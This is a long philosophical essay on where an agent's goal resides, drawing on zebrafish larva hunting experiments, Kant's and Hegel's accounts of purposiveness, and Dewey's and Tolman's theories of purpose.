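# Where a goal resides: inside the agent, in its surroundings, or in the activity between them

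## What it means to ask where a goal is

Behaviour is goal-directed when it tends to the same end from different starting points and after disturbances. Hunting animals, seedlings growing upward and people running errands all show it, and so do some machines. Teleology, the study of ends and purposes, has tried to explain such behaviour since Plato and Aristotle, and much of the argument is about where the goal is. Some philosophers and scientists place it inside the agent, as an intention or an inner target. Others place it in the surroundings that steer the agent, or treat it as part of an observer's description. A further view, which this report calls the interaction claim, is that purpose arises in, or consists in, the exchange between an agent and its environment. Those who hold this view usually distinguish the purpose an agent starts with from the purpose that takes shape as it acts.

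"Where" is partly a figure of speech. Asking where a goal is means asking which facts make it true that an agent has that goal. Someone would have to examine those facts to discover the goal, or change them to alter it.

### A hunt, and what it contains

The larva of the zebrafish, a small freshwater fish, starts to hunt paramecia and other single-celled organisms about five days after fertilisation. It is a useful example because its brain is transparent enough for researchers to record from it during a hunt. Zhu and Goodhill (2023) describe the usual sequence in *From perception to behavior*. The larva swims in short bursts separated by pauses, and it most often detects prey about 3 millimetres away. Its eyes then swing inward, which gives it a small zone of binocular vision straight ahead. It turns toward the prey, closes the distance in a few more bursts, and lunges or sucks the prey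 in. The whole hunt takes one to three seconds. Sometimes the larva appears to give up and swims away, and Zhu and Goodhill list the reasons for this as an open question. Hunger changes the larva's behaviour before a hunt begins, so that it pauses for less time between swims and treats larger objects as prey.

Hunger is a drive, an inner state that moves an agent to act but need not specify what the agent acts toward. The Soviet psychologist A. N. Leontiev held, in *Activity and Personality*, that a need acquires a definite object only when something first satisfies it. An intention does have an object. In an example from McShea and Babcock (2024), *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology*, someone pictures a yard free of pine cones, decides to clear it, stops for a snack and then for a more urgent chore, and eventually heads out to the yard. It is doubtful that a five-day-old fish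 has intentions, but it may have an inner target that serves some of the same functions. Drives, intentions and inner targets are all forms of subjective purpose, which is the purpose an agent has before or apart from acting.

Objective purpose is the purpose as it takes effect in activity and its results. (Hegel gave the term a further sense.) In this hunt, it is the chase that bends to follow this particular paramecium, and the capture. The larva also burns energy, stirs the water and ends up in a different corner of the dish, but these are mere results. Babcock and McShea (2021), in *An externalist teleology*, illustrate the difference with a shopper who goes out for milk and happens to meet a friend, who repays a debt. The trip led to the payment, but the payment was not its purpose, even if the shopper also wanted the money back.

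We can tell that the milk was the shopper's goal and the money was not by considering how the trip would have gone in other circumstances. If the shop had run out of milk, the shopper would have tried another. If the friend had stayed at home, the shopper would still have bought the milk and gone home unpaid. McShea and Babcock use two older terms for this pattern. Persistence is returning to a course after a disturbance, and plasticity is reaching the same course from different starting points. A bacterium climbing a food gradient shows both, because it constantly strays and recovers, and it can begin the climb from wherever it enters the gradient. A thrown ball knocked aside by a gust, by contrast, does not return to its old path. We can use persistence and plasticity to identify goal-directed behaviour, but not to determine where the goal is.

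### Where the goal of the hunt might be

On the internal view, a goal is a state of the animal that represents or sets an end and causes the behaviour. *Pretectal neurons control hunting behaviour* (Antinucci, Folgueira and Bianco, 2019) provides some of the most direct evidence for this view. The researchers altered single neurons in the pretectum, a small visual region of the brain, so that blue light would activate them, then shone the light on zebrafish larvae in water without prey. For 23 of the 70 neurons tested, the light set off a hunting sequence in which the eyes converged and the larva turned and swam on in a series of bursts. Some sequences ended with what looked like a capture. Without the light, the same larvae did none of this. When the researchers destroyed about 90% of these cells with a laser, larvae began fewer hunts and caught less prey, but their swimming speed and their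 escapes from looming shapes did not change.

So a state inside the animal can start a hunt when there is no prey. It is less clear that this state includes the goal of the hunt. Without prey, which way the larva first turned depended largely on which type of neuron the light had activated, and the chase had no target. Antinucci and colleagues describe a command system that operates downstream of the perception of prey, which sounds more like something that starts a hunt than something that specifies what to hunt.

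The external view places the source of direction in a larger structure surrounding the goal-directed thing. McShea (2012), in *Upper-directed systems*, counted a food-seeking organism among the examples, and McShea and Babcock use a sunflower to argue for the view. Mechanisms in the plant turn the flower head, but they contain no information about where the sun is. The light provides that information, and if a passing animal bends the plant the wrong way, the light is still there to direct it back. Similarly, the larva cannot tell where a paramecium is until light from the paramecium reaches its eye. In the dark, Zhu and Goodhill report, hunts are rare and seem to start only when prey touches the fish. But the same light from the same speck can attract a starved larva and repel a fed one, which is a problem for the external view. McShea and Babcock also caution everyone in this dispute that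 "internal" and "external" have no definite meaning until someone names the system. For example, the chemical gradients that guide cells in an embryo are outside each cell but inside the embryo.

Anyone who locates the goal in the activity between animal and surroundings will look at how the hunt unfolds. In *Visually driven chaining of elementary swim patterns into a goal-directed motor sequence*, Trivedi and Bollmann (2013) filmed 30 complete hunts, each with a single paramecium in the dish. They measured the angle between the larva's heading and the prey before every swim, and the larva's turn closely matched that angle (a correlation of 0.97). A turn typically left the fish about 8 degrees off, and the next swim corrected for the remaining error. They then lightly restrained larvae in front of virtual prey that moved in response to the larva's own swimming. If the prey appeared within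 a narrow range of places and times after one swim, the next swim came sooner.

No initial plan fixes such a path, because each swim depends on how the last one changed what the larva sees. But a defender of the internal view can accept this and reply that the exchange between the fish and its surroundings determines only the route, while the goal of catching the prey stays inside the fish. Trivedi and Bollmann even suggest that the larva may form an expectation, which is an inner state, of where the prey will be next.

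The remaining view is the observer view, on which a goal is part of someone's description of a system and not a further fact about the system. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) defend a version of it in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*. They examine a definition on which a mouse in a maze has the goal of reaching cheese to the extent that the hypothesis "it is optimising for cheese" predicts its moves well. Without the cheese, every route is equally good, so a search can't be distinguished from aimless wandering. Even when the cheese is there, it is unclear which goal the mouse has. It might be after that piece of cheese, any cheese, some ingredient of cheese, or an end to hunger. They conclude that goal-directedness indicates only the fit between a formal model and the system it models.

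An observer chooses which descriptions to compare, but which one fits better depends on how the larva behaves. If it pursues small moving things, it should chase a dot on a screen, but not if it pursues only things that will nourish it. Larvae do chase the dot, so the first description fits better.

### Four readings of the interaction claim

The claim that purpose belongs to the interaction between organism and environment can mean at least four things, and an argument for one may not support any of the others.

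Saying that a goal resides in the activity between agent and surroundings can be a claim about origin, that goals come about through exchange with an environment. A goal that was complete before any relevant exchange would count against it. The larva looks like such a case, since hunting is innate and, on Zhu and Goodhill's account, larvae with no experience of live prey still hunt, though less often and less successfully. A defender can reply that the exchange took place over evolutionary time, through generations of ancestors that lived among paramecia. That is plausible, but it is a different claim, about a different period, and unless the defender names the period in advance, no finding could count against it. Even if a goal did originate in exchange, it could now be entirely inside the agent, as a scar made by a knife is entirely in the skin.

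The thesis can be read as a claim about content, that is, about what makes something one goal rather than another. On this reading, it would be false if an inner state alone determined the goal, so that the animal would have the same goal in any surroundings. The larva's visual system responds to size and speed, which a paramecium and a dot on a screen can share, so the response doesn't distinguish "food" from "small moving speck". The two differ because paramecia feed the fish and dots do not, which is a fact about the fish and the paramecium together. An opponent can still argue that the goal is only the speck and that the feeding is a fortunate result.

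On the boldest version, the constitution reading, having a goal consists in the exchange itself. Any goal that persists after the exchange has stopped would count against this. The person who means to clear the pine cones still has that goal while eating a snack indoors, with no cone in sight, which is awkward for the constitution reading unless its defenders treat the snack as part of a longer activity or restrict the claim to simpler creatures. The larva that hunts under blue light is a weaker counterexample than it seems. With no prey, there is no course for it to return to after a disturbance, so a defender can answer that it goes through the motions of hunting without having the goal. Defenders also have to show more than that the goal depends on the exchange, since a fish cannot hunt without oxygen and nobody concludes that its goal is partly made of oxygen.

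There is also a modest reading, about evidence, on which nobody can tell what an agent's goal is without watching it deal with its surroundings, preferably in several settings. This reading would be false if someone could identify an agent's goal from its inner states alone and correctly predict what the agent would pursue in untested conditions. Antinucci and colleagues came some way toward this, but they first identified the hunting-related neurons by recording from larvae while virtual prey moved past. The evidence reading seems to be common sense about animals, and it could be true even if the constitution reading is false, just as doctors learn of a fracture from an X-ray although the fracture does not consist in the X-ray.

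### The substitution test

One way to investigate where a goal is located is to change one part of a system, hold the rest fixed, and see whether the system reaches a different end. We can call this the substitution test. Researchers can run it on zebrafish larvae by changing either the larva or its surroundings.

Puvvada, Hladnik and colleagues (2026), in *The tectal melanocortin system modulates energy-dependent visual avoidance behavior in zebrafish*, showed starved and fed larvae the same moving dots, in six sizes from 1 to 30 degrees of the animal's view. Starved larvae preferred the small dots, and fed larvae were readier to avoid them. When the team gave starved larvae melanotan-II, a drug that mimics one of the brain's satiety signals, they responded much as fed larvae did, though they had not eaten. The dots had not changed, so the difference lay in the animal. A change in the surroundings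 can also alter the response of an animal whose state stays the same. The larva that approaches a small spot turns away from a large one, which Zhu and Goodhill attribute to a rough sorting of the world into prey and predators.

Both results are sound, and together they show a limit of the test. It can return more than one location, because several parts of a system may each change the end the system reaches. We also cannot give each part a fixed share of the credit, because the effect of hunger varied with the size of the dot. The effect was clear for dots of 1 and 2 degrees, but Puvvada and colleagues found no significant difference in preference between starved and fed fish for dots of 10 degrees and above. A supporter of the interaction claim would expect some dependence of this kind, but so would a supporter of the internal view who thinks that hunger resets an inner threshold for what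 to avoid.

The test also needs care. Destroying the pretectal neurons reduces hunting, but so does switching off the lights, and so presumably would damaging the tail. A change that merely disables the animal does not show where its goal was. A substitution is informative when the system then pursues a different end competently, as a heating system does when someone turns up the thermostat. Holding everything else fixed is hard in a chase, because each altered turn changes what the fish sees next. The experimenter also has to decide what counts as a different end. The drug's main effect was to make larvae avoid small dots more often, with no significant change overall in how often they approached them, and Puvvada and colleagues conclude that this pathway governs how the fish spends energy, not how much it eats. The end may not have changed if it is described as "getting food", but it did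 if it is described as "keeping clear of small specks". This gives the observer view some support, because the fish does not determine which description an experimenter should use.

Where a goal resides matters to anyone who gives a machine an objective. *A Matter of Time* (2026) draws a common contrast between a living thing, whose own organisation generates its most basic goal of staying viable, and a machine, whose goal someone outside it usually specifies in advance. But if the surroundings help determine which end a system reaches, specifying the objective is not enough, because a machine that reached the intended end in one setting may reach a different one in another with the same objective.

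## Hegel: the subjective end, the means and the realised end

The distinction between living things that have their own goals and machines that get their goals from someone else is much older than computing. Immanuel Kant drew a version of it in the *Critique of Judgement* (1790), and G. W. F. Hegel built on it in the *Science of Logic* (1812–16), where one chapter follows a purpose from an inner urge to an actual result. Hegel thought Kant had found the right distinction but refused to say whether it applies to anything in the world.

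### Kant's two kinds of purposiveness

Kant called a thing externally purposive when it is useful to something else. Rivers deposit mud in which plants can grow, and the sea left sandy soil that suits pine trees when it withdrew from northern lands. Kant denied that this usefulness makes the mud or the sand a purpose of nature. The new ground takes as much from sea life as it gives to life on land, and we can explain the sand by the retreat of the sea without mentioning pines. A useful thing counts as a purpose of nature only if the thing that benefits is itself a purpose of nature, and we can't establish that by observing what benefits. For example, reindeer make human life possible in Lapland, but Kant saw no reason why people had to live there.

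Internal purposiveness belongs to a thing that is, in Kant's provisional phrase, both cause and effect of itself. His example is a tree, which produces other trees of its kind and grows by turning outside material into its own substance. Its leaves depend on the tree, but the tree also depends on them, since losing them repeatedly will kill it. In a watch, by contrast, one wheel moves another but does not make it, and the watch cannot replace a missing part. Kreines (2020), in *Hegel*, finds two requirements in this analysis. The parts must be there because of their role in the whole, which is true of both the watch and the tree. The whole must also owe its form to its own parts and not to an outside designer, which is true only of the tree. Andreas Weber and Francisco Varela later revived this conception of the organism.

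But Kant denied that we can know of anything that meets both requirements. A whole that does not exist yet can bring about its own parts only if someone has the idea of it beforehand, as a watchmaker does, and then it is an artefact. So Kant treated internal purposiveness as a rule for investigating organisms. In sections 75 to 77 of the *Critique*, he wrote that we do not observe purposes in nature but add them in thought, as a guide. He assigned the rule to "reflecting" judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Aesthetics and Teleology* explains that in reflecting judgement we look for a concept to fit a particular thing, whereas in "determining" judgement we apply a concept we already have. Kant thought we could not do without the rule, and he called it absurd to hope for a second Newton who would explain a blade of grass by mechanical laws alone. But he also refused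 to rule out that nature contains such an explanation.

Kant's view is close to the observer view, but an observer who describes a mouse as seeking cheese can choose another description, whereas Kant believed that all human beings have to judge organisms as purposive. He also believed that real purposiveness, if there is any, would depend on what the world is like, in a way that we cannot know.

Hegel objected that Kant had left out the only philosophically interesting question, whether mechanism or purpose is the true principle. If both are only maxims that we apply depending on the occasion, they describe how we investigate trees but don't establish whether a tree has a purpose.

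### From the wish to the ploughed field

Hegel's chapter on teleology is abstract and has few examples. Most of it concerns "the Notion" (also translated as "the Concept"), by which he means the general form or kind that makes a thing what it is, not just an idea in someone's head. To make the chapter easier to follow, suppose that a farmer wants a field ready for sowing.

Hegel begins with the subjective end, which he describes as an urge to give itself outward existence. A farmer's end, for example, already has a definite content (this field, turned over and free of weeds), but that content is still only inward. The field exists independently of the plan and obeys mechanical and chemical laws, whatever the farmer wants. Hegel calls such an end finite because its content is limited and because it presupposes a world that it did not make. Realising it means bringing the field into line with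 the plan, so that the plan no longer exists only in the farmer.

Maraguat (2022), in *Hegel's Case for Means and Ends*, warns against assuming that a subjective end must be an intention, because Hegel's first examples in his *Encyclopaedia* are need and drive. An ox looking for grass would be as good an example as a farmer. But Hegel gives the subjective end a content from the start, so it is more definite than a hunger that does not yet have an object.

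A farmer who wants to turn the soil needs a means, such as a plough. Hegel calls the means a "middle term", an expression from logic. In the argument that Socrates is human, that humans are mortal and that Socrates is therefore mortal, "human" is the middle term because it connects "Socrates" with "mortal". The plough connects the farmer's purpose with the soil because it has something in common with each. It is a solid object, so it can push against the soil, and its shape and use come from the purpose. The connection is loose, because the iron has no inherent tie to ploughing and a spade could replace the plough. But once the farmer is using the plough, the end is an activity and no longer just an urge.

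The plough acts on the soil by ordinary mechanics, but the farmer's purpose directs the process. She lets the plough scrape the ground and wear out in place of her own body, which Hegel calls the cunning of reason. When the field is ready, the end is realised. Its content is the same as it was at the beginning, but it now exists outside the farmer. Hegel concludes that in purposive activity the end is also the beginning, and that "only what already exists comes into existence".

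### Why the plough outranks the harvest

Hegel then remarks that the plough is "more honourable" than the enjoyments people get from it. The farmer's end, perhaps a good dinner, is limited and could easily have been different, so it isn't especially rational. The rational part is the ordering of things towards an end, and the plough gives that ordering an outward existence because it keeps its form while it works in the soil. The plough is still there next spring, after the farmer has eaten the dinner and become hungry again. Hegel adds that human beings have power over nature through their tools, while their ends keep them subject to it. Marx, and through him Leontiev, drew on this account of tools.

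Yang and Yeomans (2023), in *Taking the Teleology of History Seriously*, point out that the ox's effort and the farmer's time are also means, but unlike a plough, they leave nothing behind. People shape and maintain the plough harvest after harvest, so it becomes a record of how their ends and their circumstances have affected each other.

Hegel ranks the plough only against the finite ends of external purposiveness, and Yang and Yeomans note that he would not place it above an end such as freedom. Durability is also a weak reason by itself, since a boulder in the field will outlast any plough, and Hegel himself says a few paragraphs after the plough passage that a means is destined to be used up. Unlike the boulder, the plough stays fit for a purpose, but only as long as someone wants crops. Hegel therefore gives good grounds for thinking that a purpose can take a lasting, public form outside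 anyone's mind, but not that the tool could have the purpose on its own.

### The regress of means

The farmer needed a plough because nothing joined her purpose to the soil. But the plough is also an object, as separate from her purpose as the soil is, so she needs a means of getting hold of it, such as her hands. Her hands are objects too, so she needs a means of getting hold of them, and so on without end. Hegel finds the same difficulty between the plough and the soil, which are also independent things that something has to join. If a purpose is external to every object, it never reaches any of them. Maraguat compares this with Zeno's paradoxes of motion, in which a journey divides into endlessly many smaller ones.

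Hegel's regress argument is more convincing for the purpose and the plough than for the plough and the soil. A plough needs only contact to cut the soil, and Hegel himself treats their meeting as a mechanical process. But Ebeturk (2022), in *Between Chemism and Life*, observes that using something as a means is itself a purposive act. If every purposive act required a further means, nobody could begin to act.

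The natural solution is that some purposive acts need no tool. The farmer uses nothing to move her hands. Ebeturk quotes Hegel's remark in the *Encyclopaedia* that the soul of a living thing takes control of its body immediately, though a human being also has to learn to make the body an instrument. Kreines draws the same lesson from the plough. We can trace its purpose back to the people who designed and built it, but they needed means too, and the series has to end in something fit for use without anyone having made it so. A living body seems to be the only candidate.

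### Why a house is only another means

Even if the farmer succeeds, Hegel denies that she has produced more than a means. His examples are a house and a clock. A house is an end compared with the builders' tools, but its stones and beams serve their purpose only by bearing loads and by standing exposed to air, light and water, which slowly destroy them. The wheels and axles of a clock wear out through friction. Both things serve purposes outside themselves, which is also what made the plough a means. Hegel concludes that when someone imposes a purpose on an object from outside, the product is always another means.

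The ploughed field is a good example of this. It is for sowing, the sowing is for grain, the grain is for bread, and the bread fulfils its purpose only when someone destroys it by eating it.

One might object that the series stops at the farmer's satisfaction, which is not an object and need not be for the sake of anything else. But accepting this objection means accepting most of Hegel's argument, because the series then stops at a living being whose end of staying fed nobody imposed from outside.

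### From an outside end to an inner one

Hegel argues that external purposiveness produces only means, then abruptly declares that the result is an internal and objective end. Maraguat defends this crucial move but admits that many readers take it for sleight of hand.

Roughly, Hegel reasons that the regress arose because we took the object to be independent of the end. But he has already said that a means has no power to resist the end. The farmer, for example, does not have to overcome any opposition in the plough before it will serve as a plough. The object's independence was therefore only apparent. Without the assumption of independence, we no longer have a purpose on one side and an indifferent object on the other. The realised end is also a means, and the means is itself a real end. Something that is both in this way does not get its purpose from outside. It has the structure that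 Kant described in the tree, and that Hegel turns to in his next chapter, "Life".

Thompson (2022), in *Contra Teleology*, explains why Hegel thinks he is justified in calling the object's independence an illusion. Hegel claims to have shown, in the preceding chapters on mechanism and chemical processes, that such processes turn out to be the work of purpose when fully thought through. On this view, objects can serve purposes because they were never foreign to purpose. Readers who doubt those chapters have little reason to accept his claim about the object's independence.

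Without that background, part of the argument still works. If purposes and objects were wholly external to each other, no purpose could ever take effect. People do act on purposes, as when they plough a field, so the two are not wholly external. This reasoning is valid, and the premise most open to doubt is that people really act on purposes. Kreines reports that Hegel's contemporary F. H. Jacobi feared modern philosophy was leading to the opposite conclusion, that thought only observes what mechanical causes bring about.

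"Not wholly external" is a much weaker claim than "an end in itself". It would be true if objects were just easy to push around. It would also be true if a god had designed our bodies as tools for us, although Kreines notes Hegel's reply that a god outside the world would need means within it and would face the same regress. To arrive at an internal end, Hegel must also show that something produces and maintains itself, and he cannot show that from facts about ploughs, houses or clocks.

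Maraguat tries to close the gap by reading the chapter as an account of what an end is. At first, "the means is the end" is a failure, since we looked for an end and found only another means. After Hegel's turn it is a solution, because an end is realised when the result of an activity is to keep that activity going. The farmer's heart and gut, for example, sustain a body that in turn sustains them, and they are there because of what they do. Maraguat compares this with Larry Wright's 1973 analysis of functions, on which a thing has a function if it has a certain effect and is there because of that effect. On this reading, Kant's "cause and effect of itself" has a definite meaning and requires no cause that works backwards in time.

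One drawback of this solution is that everyday purposes count as purposes only because they serve a life that maintains itself, since nobody ploughs for the sake of more ploughing. Self-maintenance also may not be enough. A candle flame maintains itself by melting the wax that feeds it, but few people would say that it has a purpose. Maraguat also requires each part of the whole to cause all the others to exist, which may exclude the flame because it does not make its own wick.

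The gap is easy to miss because "objective" has two senses. Once the field is ready, the farmer's purpose is objective in the sense that it has been carried out in the world. In Hegel's further sense, a purpose is objective if it belongs to the thing itself, as staying alive belongs to the ox, whatever the farmer wants from it. Thompson finds a related double meaning in Hegel's use of "objectivity", which covers both the world that stands opposed to a purpose and what exists in its own right with nothing opposed to it. Hegel complains that the house's purpose is objective only in the sense of being carried out. Likewise, the larva's capture of a paramecium does not by itself show that the larva has an end of its own.

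### What Hegel's interpreters dispute

According to Thompson, the conventional reading is that Hegel thinks external purposes are possible only because there are internal ones. On this reading, he also thinks an internal purpose works like a natural organism as Aristotle and Kant conceived it, with a final cause, an end that explains the process leading up to it.

Kreines defends something close to both, but thinks the proof comes in the chapter on life. A watch has its parts because a designer had an idea of the whole. In a living thing, Kreines argues, the reproductive kind can take the place of the designer's idea. A new elm leaf is there because earlier leaves of the same type kept the elm alive, and nobody had to plan it. The argument depends on a strong premise, that an individual's kind is its nature and not a label for things that resemble one another. Kreines finds it harder to answer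 the objection that a species might have begun by chance, but replies that we count a watch as purposive without first asking where the watchmaker came from, so we should not require more of the elm.

Thompson accepts that external purposes depend on internal ones, but denies that internal purposes are final causes. On Thompson's reading, what Hegel calls life is a process that keeps differentiating itself with no earlier content guiding it. This differs from the common picture of an oak that is already present in the acorn and guides its growth. The clearest form of this process is reproduction, in which individuals die and others replace them. Thompson's reading is hard to reconcile with Hegel's statement that only what already exists comes into existence. Thompson could answer that the statement belongs to the discussion of external purposes, which Hegel is about to leave.

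Maraguat disagrees with both of them on reproduction. On Maraguat's reading, Hegel does not count procreation as a purposive process at all, because parents do not produce themselves, only something similar to themselves. Hegel does count the way an organism organises itself and renews its material by feeding. Maraguat also holds that Hegel completes his case by the end of the Teleology chapter and does not need the chapter on life.

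Ebeturk argues that the two chapters are in the wrong order. If the regress stops only at a body that its owner can move directly, then Hegel's account of tools already relies on life, which he has not yet derived. His *Philosophy of Nature* goes straight from chemical processes to organisms, and describes life as a chemical process made perpetual. Ebeturk thinks the *Logic* could have done the same and dealt with tools afterwards. A defender might say Hegel is inferring life as the condition that makes tools possible. Ebeturk replies that a system that is supposed to presuppose nothing cannot rely on a later idea to make an earlier one intelligible.

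This objection is serious for Hegel's system but less so for the claim that tools depend on living bodies. If anything, it supports that claim, though as something we learn from bodies rather than something Hegel deduced from the idea of a means.

### Whether the activity shapes the end

In the Teleology chapter, Hegel holds that the content of an end stays the same throughout its realisation, calling it "the permanently identical element". On this account, stony ground may change how the farmer ploughs without changing her purpose. Hegel also holds that a purpose is incomplete as long as it stays inside the agent, and that it becomes actual only through work on objects. The internal view can allow for this, as it could for the larva's chase. The interaction claim requires that the exchange with the field also contribute something to what the goal is, and Hegel gives the exchange no such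 role in this chapter.

Yang and Yeomans offer the reading most favourable to the interaction claim. They take Hegel to mean that end, means and circumstances all affect one another at the same time. An animal's need for food leads it to eat certain things, but what it eats also alters the need, as when a dog that has eaten only meat for a long time turns to grass. A damaged gut changes the need too, because the animal then has to eat more of the foods whose nutrients it absorbs badly. Yang and Yeomans conclude that ends change as agents realise them. Ploughing can work like this, since a farmer who gets a plough that can turn heavy clay may start to want a field she would never have considered before. Yang and Yeomans also think that an end is present in the pattern of an agent's attempts, even if the agent never succeeds, just as we can see that a predator is stalking before it has caught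 anything.

This is plausible as an account of purposes, but less secure as an account of Hegel. Much of the support comes from elsewhere, including his general theory of causation and his lectures on world history, in which Persia is more fully historical than China. Yang and Yeomans explain this by saying that Persia's end changed as it developed. They also quote a passage from the lectures that counts against applying the idea to organisms. Hegel says there that nothing can come between the nature of a germ and its growth, and that only spirit, which includes human consciousness and will, has to struggle to produce its end. We might reconcile the two positions by saying that the dog's end is always food and only the kind of food varies, but then we need a reason to prefer one description of the end to the other. The same difficulty arose with the larva and its dots.

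Hegel's internal purposiveness gives the interaction claim rather more support. On Maraguat's reconstruction, an organism maintains itself by using material from outside it. Its purpose therefore consists in an activity that includes an exchange with its surroundings, which is close to the constitution reading. But the exchange is very one-sided. An ox turns grass into its own body, and the grass does not affect what the ox is trying to maintain. To support the full interaction claim, one would have to keep Hegel's view that purposes are actual only in activity and drop his view that the activity leaves their content unchanged.

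## Dewey and Tolman: from impulse to purpose, 1896 to 1939

John Dewey (1859–1952), an American philosopher who had been a Hegelian in his youth, kept Hegel's view that a purpose becomes actual only in activity but gave up the view that the activity leaves the purpose's content unchanged. He was a leading pragmatist, one of a school that explains ideas by their role in action. The psychologist Edward Tolman (1886–1959), who worked mostly with rats, made purpose something experimenters could study. Both rejected the idea that an agent's goals come ready-made from inside it.

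The psychologist William McDougall was the best-known defender of that idea. In *An Introduction to Social Psychology* (1908), he defined an instinct as an inborn disposition to notice objects of a certain kind, to feel a particular emotion on perceiving them, and to feel an impulse to act toward them in a particular way. The instinct of flight, for example, comes with fear and an impulse to get away. On his account, instincts supply the ends of everything we do, reasoning only finds the means, and an animal without instincts would be like a clock without its mainspring. Evidence that animals learn does not by itself refute him, because he thought experience could change what sets off an instinct and which movements follow, while the emotion and the aim at its core stay the same.

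### The child and the candle

Dewey first attacked this way of thinking twelve years before McDougall's book, when he criticised the idea of the reflex arc. In a reflex arc, a stimulus excites a sense organ, the excitation passes through the nervous system, and a movement follows. Psychologists had begun to use the arc as a general model of behaviour, and a standard example came from William James. A child sees a candle and reaches for it, then feels a burn and pulls back. On the usual account, the light is the stimulus for reaching and the burn is the stimulus for pulling back.

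Dewey, in *The Reflex Arc Concept in Psychology* (1896), accepted this as a rough description but thought it started in the wrong place. Before reaching, the child is already looking, which means moving the head and eyes and keeping them on the flame. What the child sees depends on those movements. The child keeps looking while reaching. The eyes guide the hand, and the hand's task keeps the eyes on the candle, so the looking becomes part of a larger act. The burn completes that act and changes what the child sees, because the flame now looks like something that hurts. If the burn merely replaced the light with a new sensation, the child would learn nothing about candles from it.

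Dewey called the whole act a coordination. "Stimulus" and "response" are names for roles that phases of the act play, and neither phase comes first. He preferred to call it a circuit, since the movement changes what the child senses and the sensing changes the movement. Engineers would later study this kind of loop as feedback. Even a sudden loud noise fits this description. It is a different experience for someone hunting, someone reading and someone keeping watch alone in the dark, because each is already doing something when it comes.

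Dewey accepted that the noise, as a physical event, shook the air before anybody heard it. His claim was about what the noise is for the person who hears it, and we need to know that to explain why the watcher runs and the hunter turns toward the sound.

According to Dewey, stimulus and response become distinct for a child only when an act meets some difficulty. If reaching for bright things has sometimes led to a good game, sometimes to food and sometimes to a burn, the child hesitates. Until the child works out what sort of light this is, there is no definite stimulus, and so no definite response. A hen that settles on her eggs when she touches them has no such problem, because the acts in a well-developed instinct already follow an order that serves the end. Dewey warned against describing the hesitating child as if the order of acts were equally settled. If the outcome had already existed,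 he wrote, the process would have been unnecessary. This is almost the reverse of Hegel's statement that only what already exists comes into existence.

Dewey also complained that psychologists who start with separate stimuli and responses have to trace each movement either to pressure from the environment or to an unexplained push from within the organism. This criticizes both the external and internal views, and McDougall's instincts would count as pushes from within. But Dewey did not establish that purpose belongs to the exchange. He held that we can tell stimulus from response only by assuming that a series of acts serves some end, and he said in a footnote that he was not asking whether the end is real. His examples include a self-binding reaper, which cuts grain and ties it in bundles, and a plant producing seed. Someone with the observer view could agree with all of this.

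### From impulse to plan

Four decades later, Dewey, in *Experience & Education* (1938), set out how a purpose forms. It starts with an impulse, which turns into a desire when something obstructs it. The desire becomes a purpose only if the agent foresees what acting on it will lead to. For that, the agent has to observe the surrounding conditions, recall similar cases or ask people with more experience, and judge from all this what is likely to happen. In Dewey's example, a baby reaches for a flame because it is bright, but the flame's significance is that it burns, which the baby can learn only from experience.

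Dewey's main example is a man who wants a new home. However strong the desire, he cannot act on it directly. He has to decide what kind of house he wants and how many rooms it needs, have plans drawn, work out what he can afford, and compare sites by price and by their distance from his work and from schools. Dewey points out that these facts are "no part of the original desire", but the man has to take them into account before the desire becomes a purpose. Dewey adds that even walking depends on the ground as well as the walker.

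Foresight alone does not move anyone, however. Dewey calls desires "the ultimate moving springs of action", and here he sounds surprisingly like McDougall. But McDougall's instinct supplies both the force and the aim, whereas Dewey's impulse, rather like a drive, supplies the force and leaves much of the aim to be worked out.

The man in the example does want a home from the start, though. A defender of the internal view can say that his end was complete before he looked at any sites, and that everything afterwards was a search for means. Dewey's best answer is that nobody can build "a home" in general. While looking into sites and prices, the man may discover that he would rather have a garden than a short journey to work. If he had no preference between the two before, his inquiry has settled part of what he wants.

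### The roast pig

In *Theory of Valuation* (1939), Dewey used the term "end-in-view" for a foreseen result that guides what an agent does now. An end-in-view is a plan, and trying the means can change it. If the house-builder finds the plot is marshy, he may end up wanting a smaller house on higher ground. Hegel had complained that a finished house is only another means. Dewey agreed that every result becomes a means to something further, but he didn't consider this a defect.

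Dewey retold a comic story by the essayist Charles Lamb to attack the idea that ends have a fixed value whatever the means. A house burns down with pigs inside. Searching the ruins, the owners scorch their fingers on a roasted pig, put their fingers in their mouths and discover that the pork is delicious. From then on, whenever they want roast pork, they build a house, shut pigs in it and burn it down. Dewey argued that if the value of an end had nothing to do with the means, this would not be absurd, because the owners get exactly what they want. It is absurd only when we judge the pork together with the loss of the house.

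An opponent who thinks ends are fixed can still explain the joke. The owners presumably want houses as well as pork, and anyone who wants both can see that burning down a house is a foolish way to cook. So the story shows that we weigh ends against each other, but not that weighing them changes them. The beginning of the story supports Dewey better, because nobody wanted roast pork until the accident, and examining people's wishes beforehand would not have revealed that end.

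### Purpose without foresight

On Dewey's 1938 account, a zebrafish larva probably has no purposes, since it is unlikely to recall similar cases and judge the consequences. Tolman's idea of purpose was less demanding. In *Instinct and Purpose* (1920), he announced that he would study "how purpose works" rather than "how it feels", and he developed this into a theory in *Purposive Behavior in Animals and Men* (1932). According to a 1932 review of the book, he defined purpose by persistence and "docility", meaning readiness to learn. By this definition, a rat in a maze has the purpose of reaching food if it keeps trying until it gets there and takes better routes on later trials. The reviewer added that experiments could show both traits even in a paramecium.

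Tolman's requirement of learning, or docility, helps answer an objection that the psychologist Clark Hull repeated in *Mind, Mechanism, and Adaptive Behavior* (1937). Nearly every raindrop reaches the sea, by way of leaves, soil, brooks and rivers, and nobody thinks that it is trying to. A definition based on persistence alone might count the raindrop as goal-directed. Docility excludes it, because a drop that spends a month in a puddle does not take a quicker route next time. Docility would also exclude an animal that pursued its prey by an unchangeable inborn routine, however well it recovered from disturbances, so Tolman's definition is narrower than the usual one for goal-directed behaviour.

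Ritchie (1964), in *Edward Chace Tolman*, credits Tolman with being the first to see that we can understand animal behaviour only if purpose and knowledge can be studied by experiment. Ritchie had worked with Tolman and was not a neutral judge, but the description is apt. Tolman's method fits the evidence reading of the interaction claim, on which we learn an animal's goal by watching it deal with its surroundings. It is less clear whether he thought purpose was anything beyond the behaviour. If the rat's purpose is just its persistence and docility, it cannot explain why the rat persists, but if the purpose causes the persistence, it seems to be an inner state.

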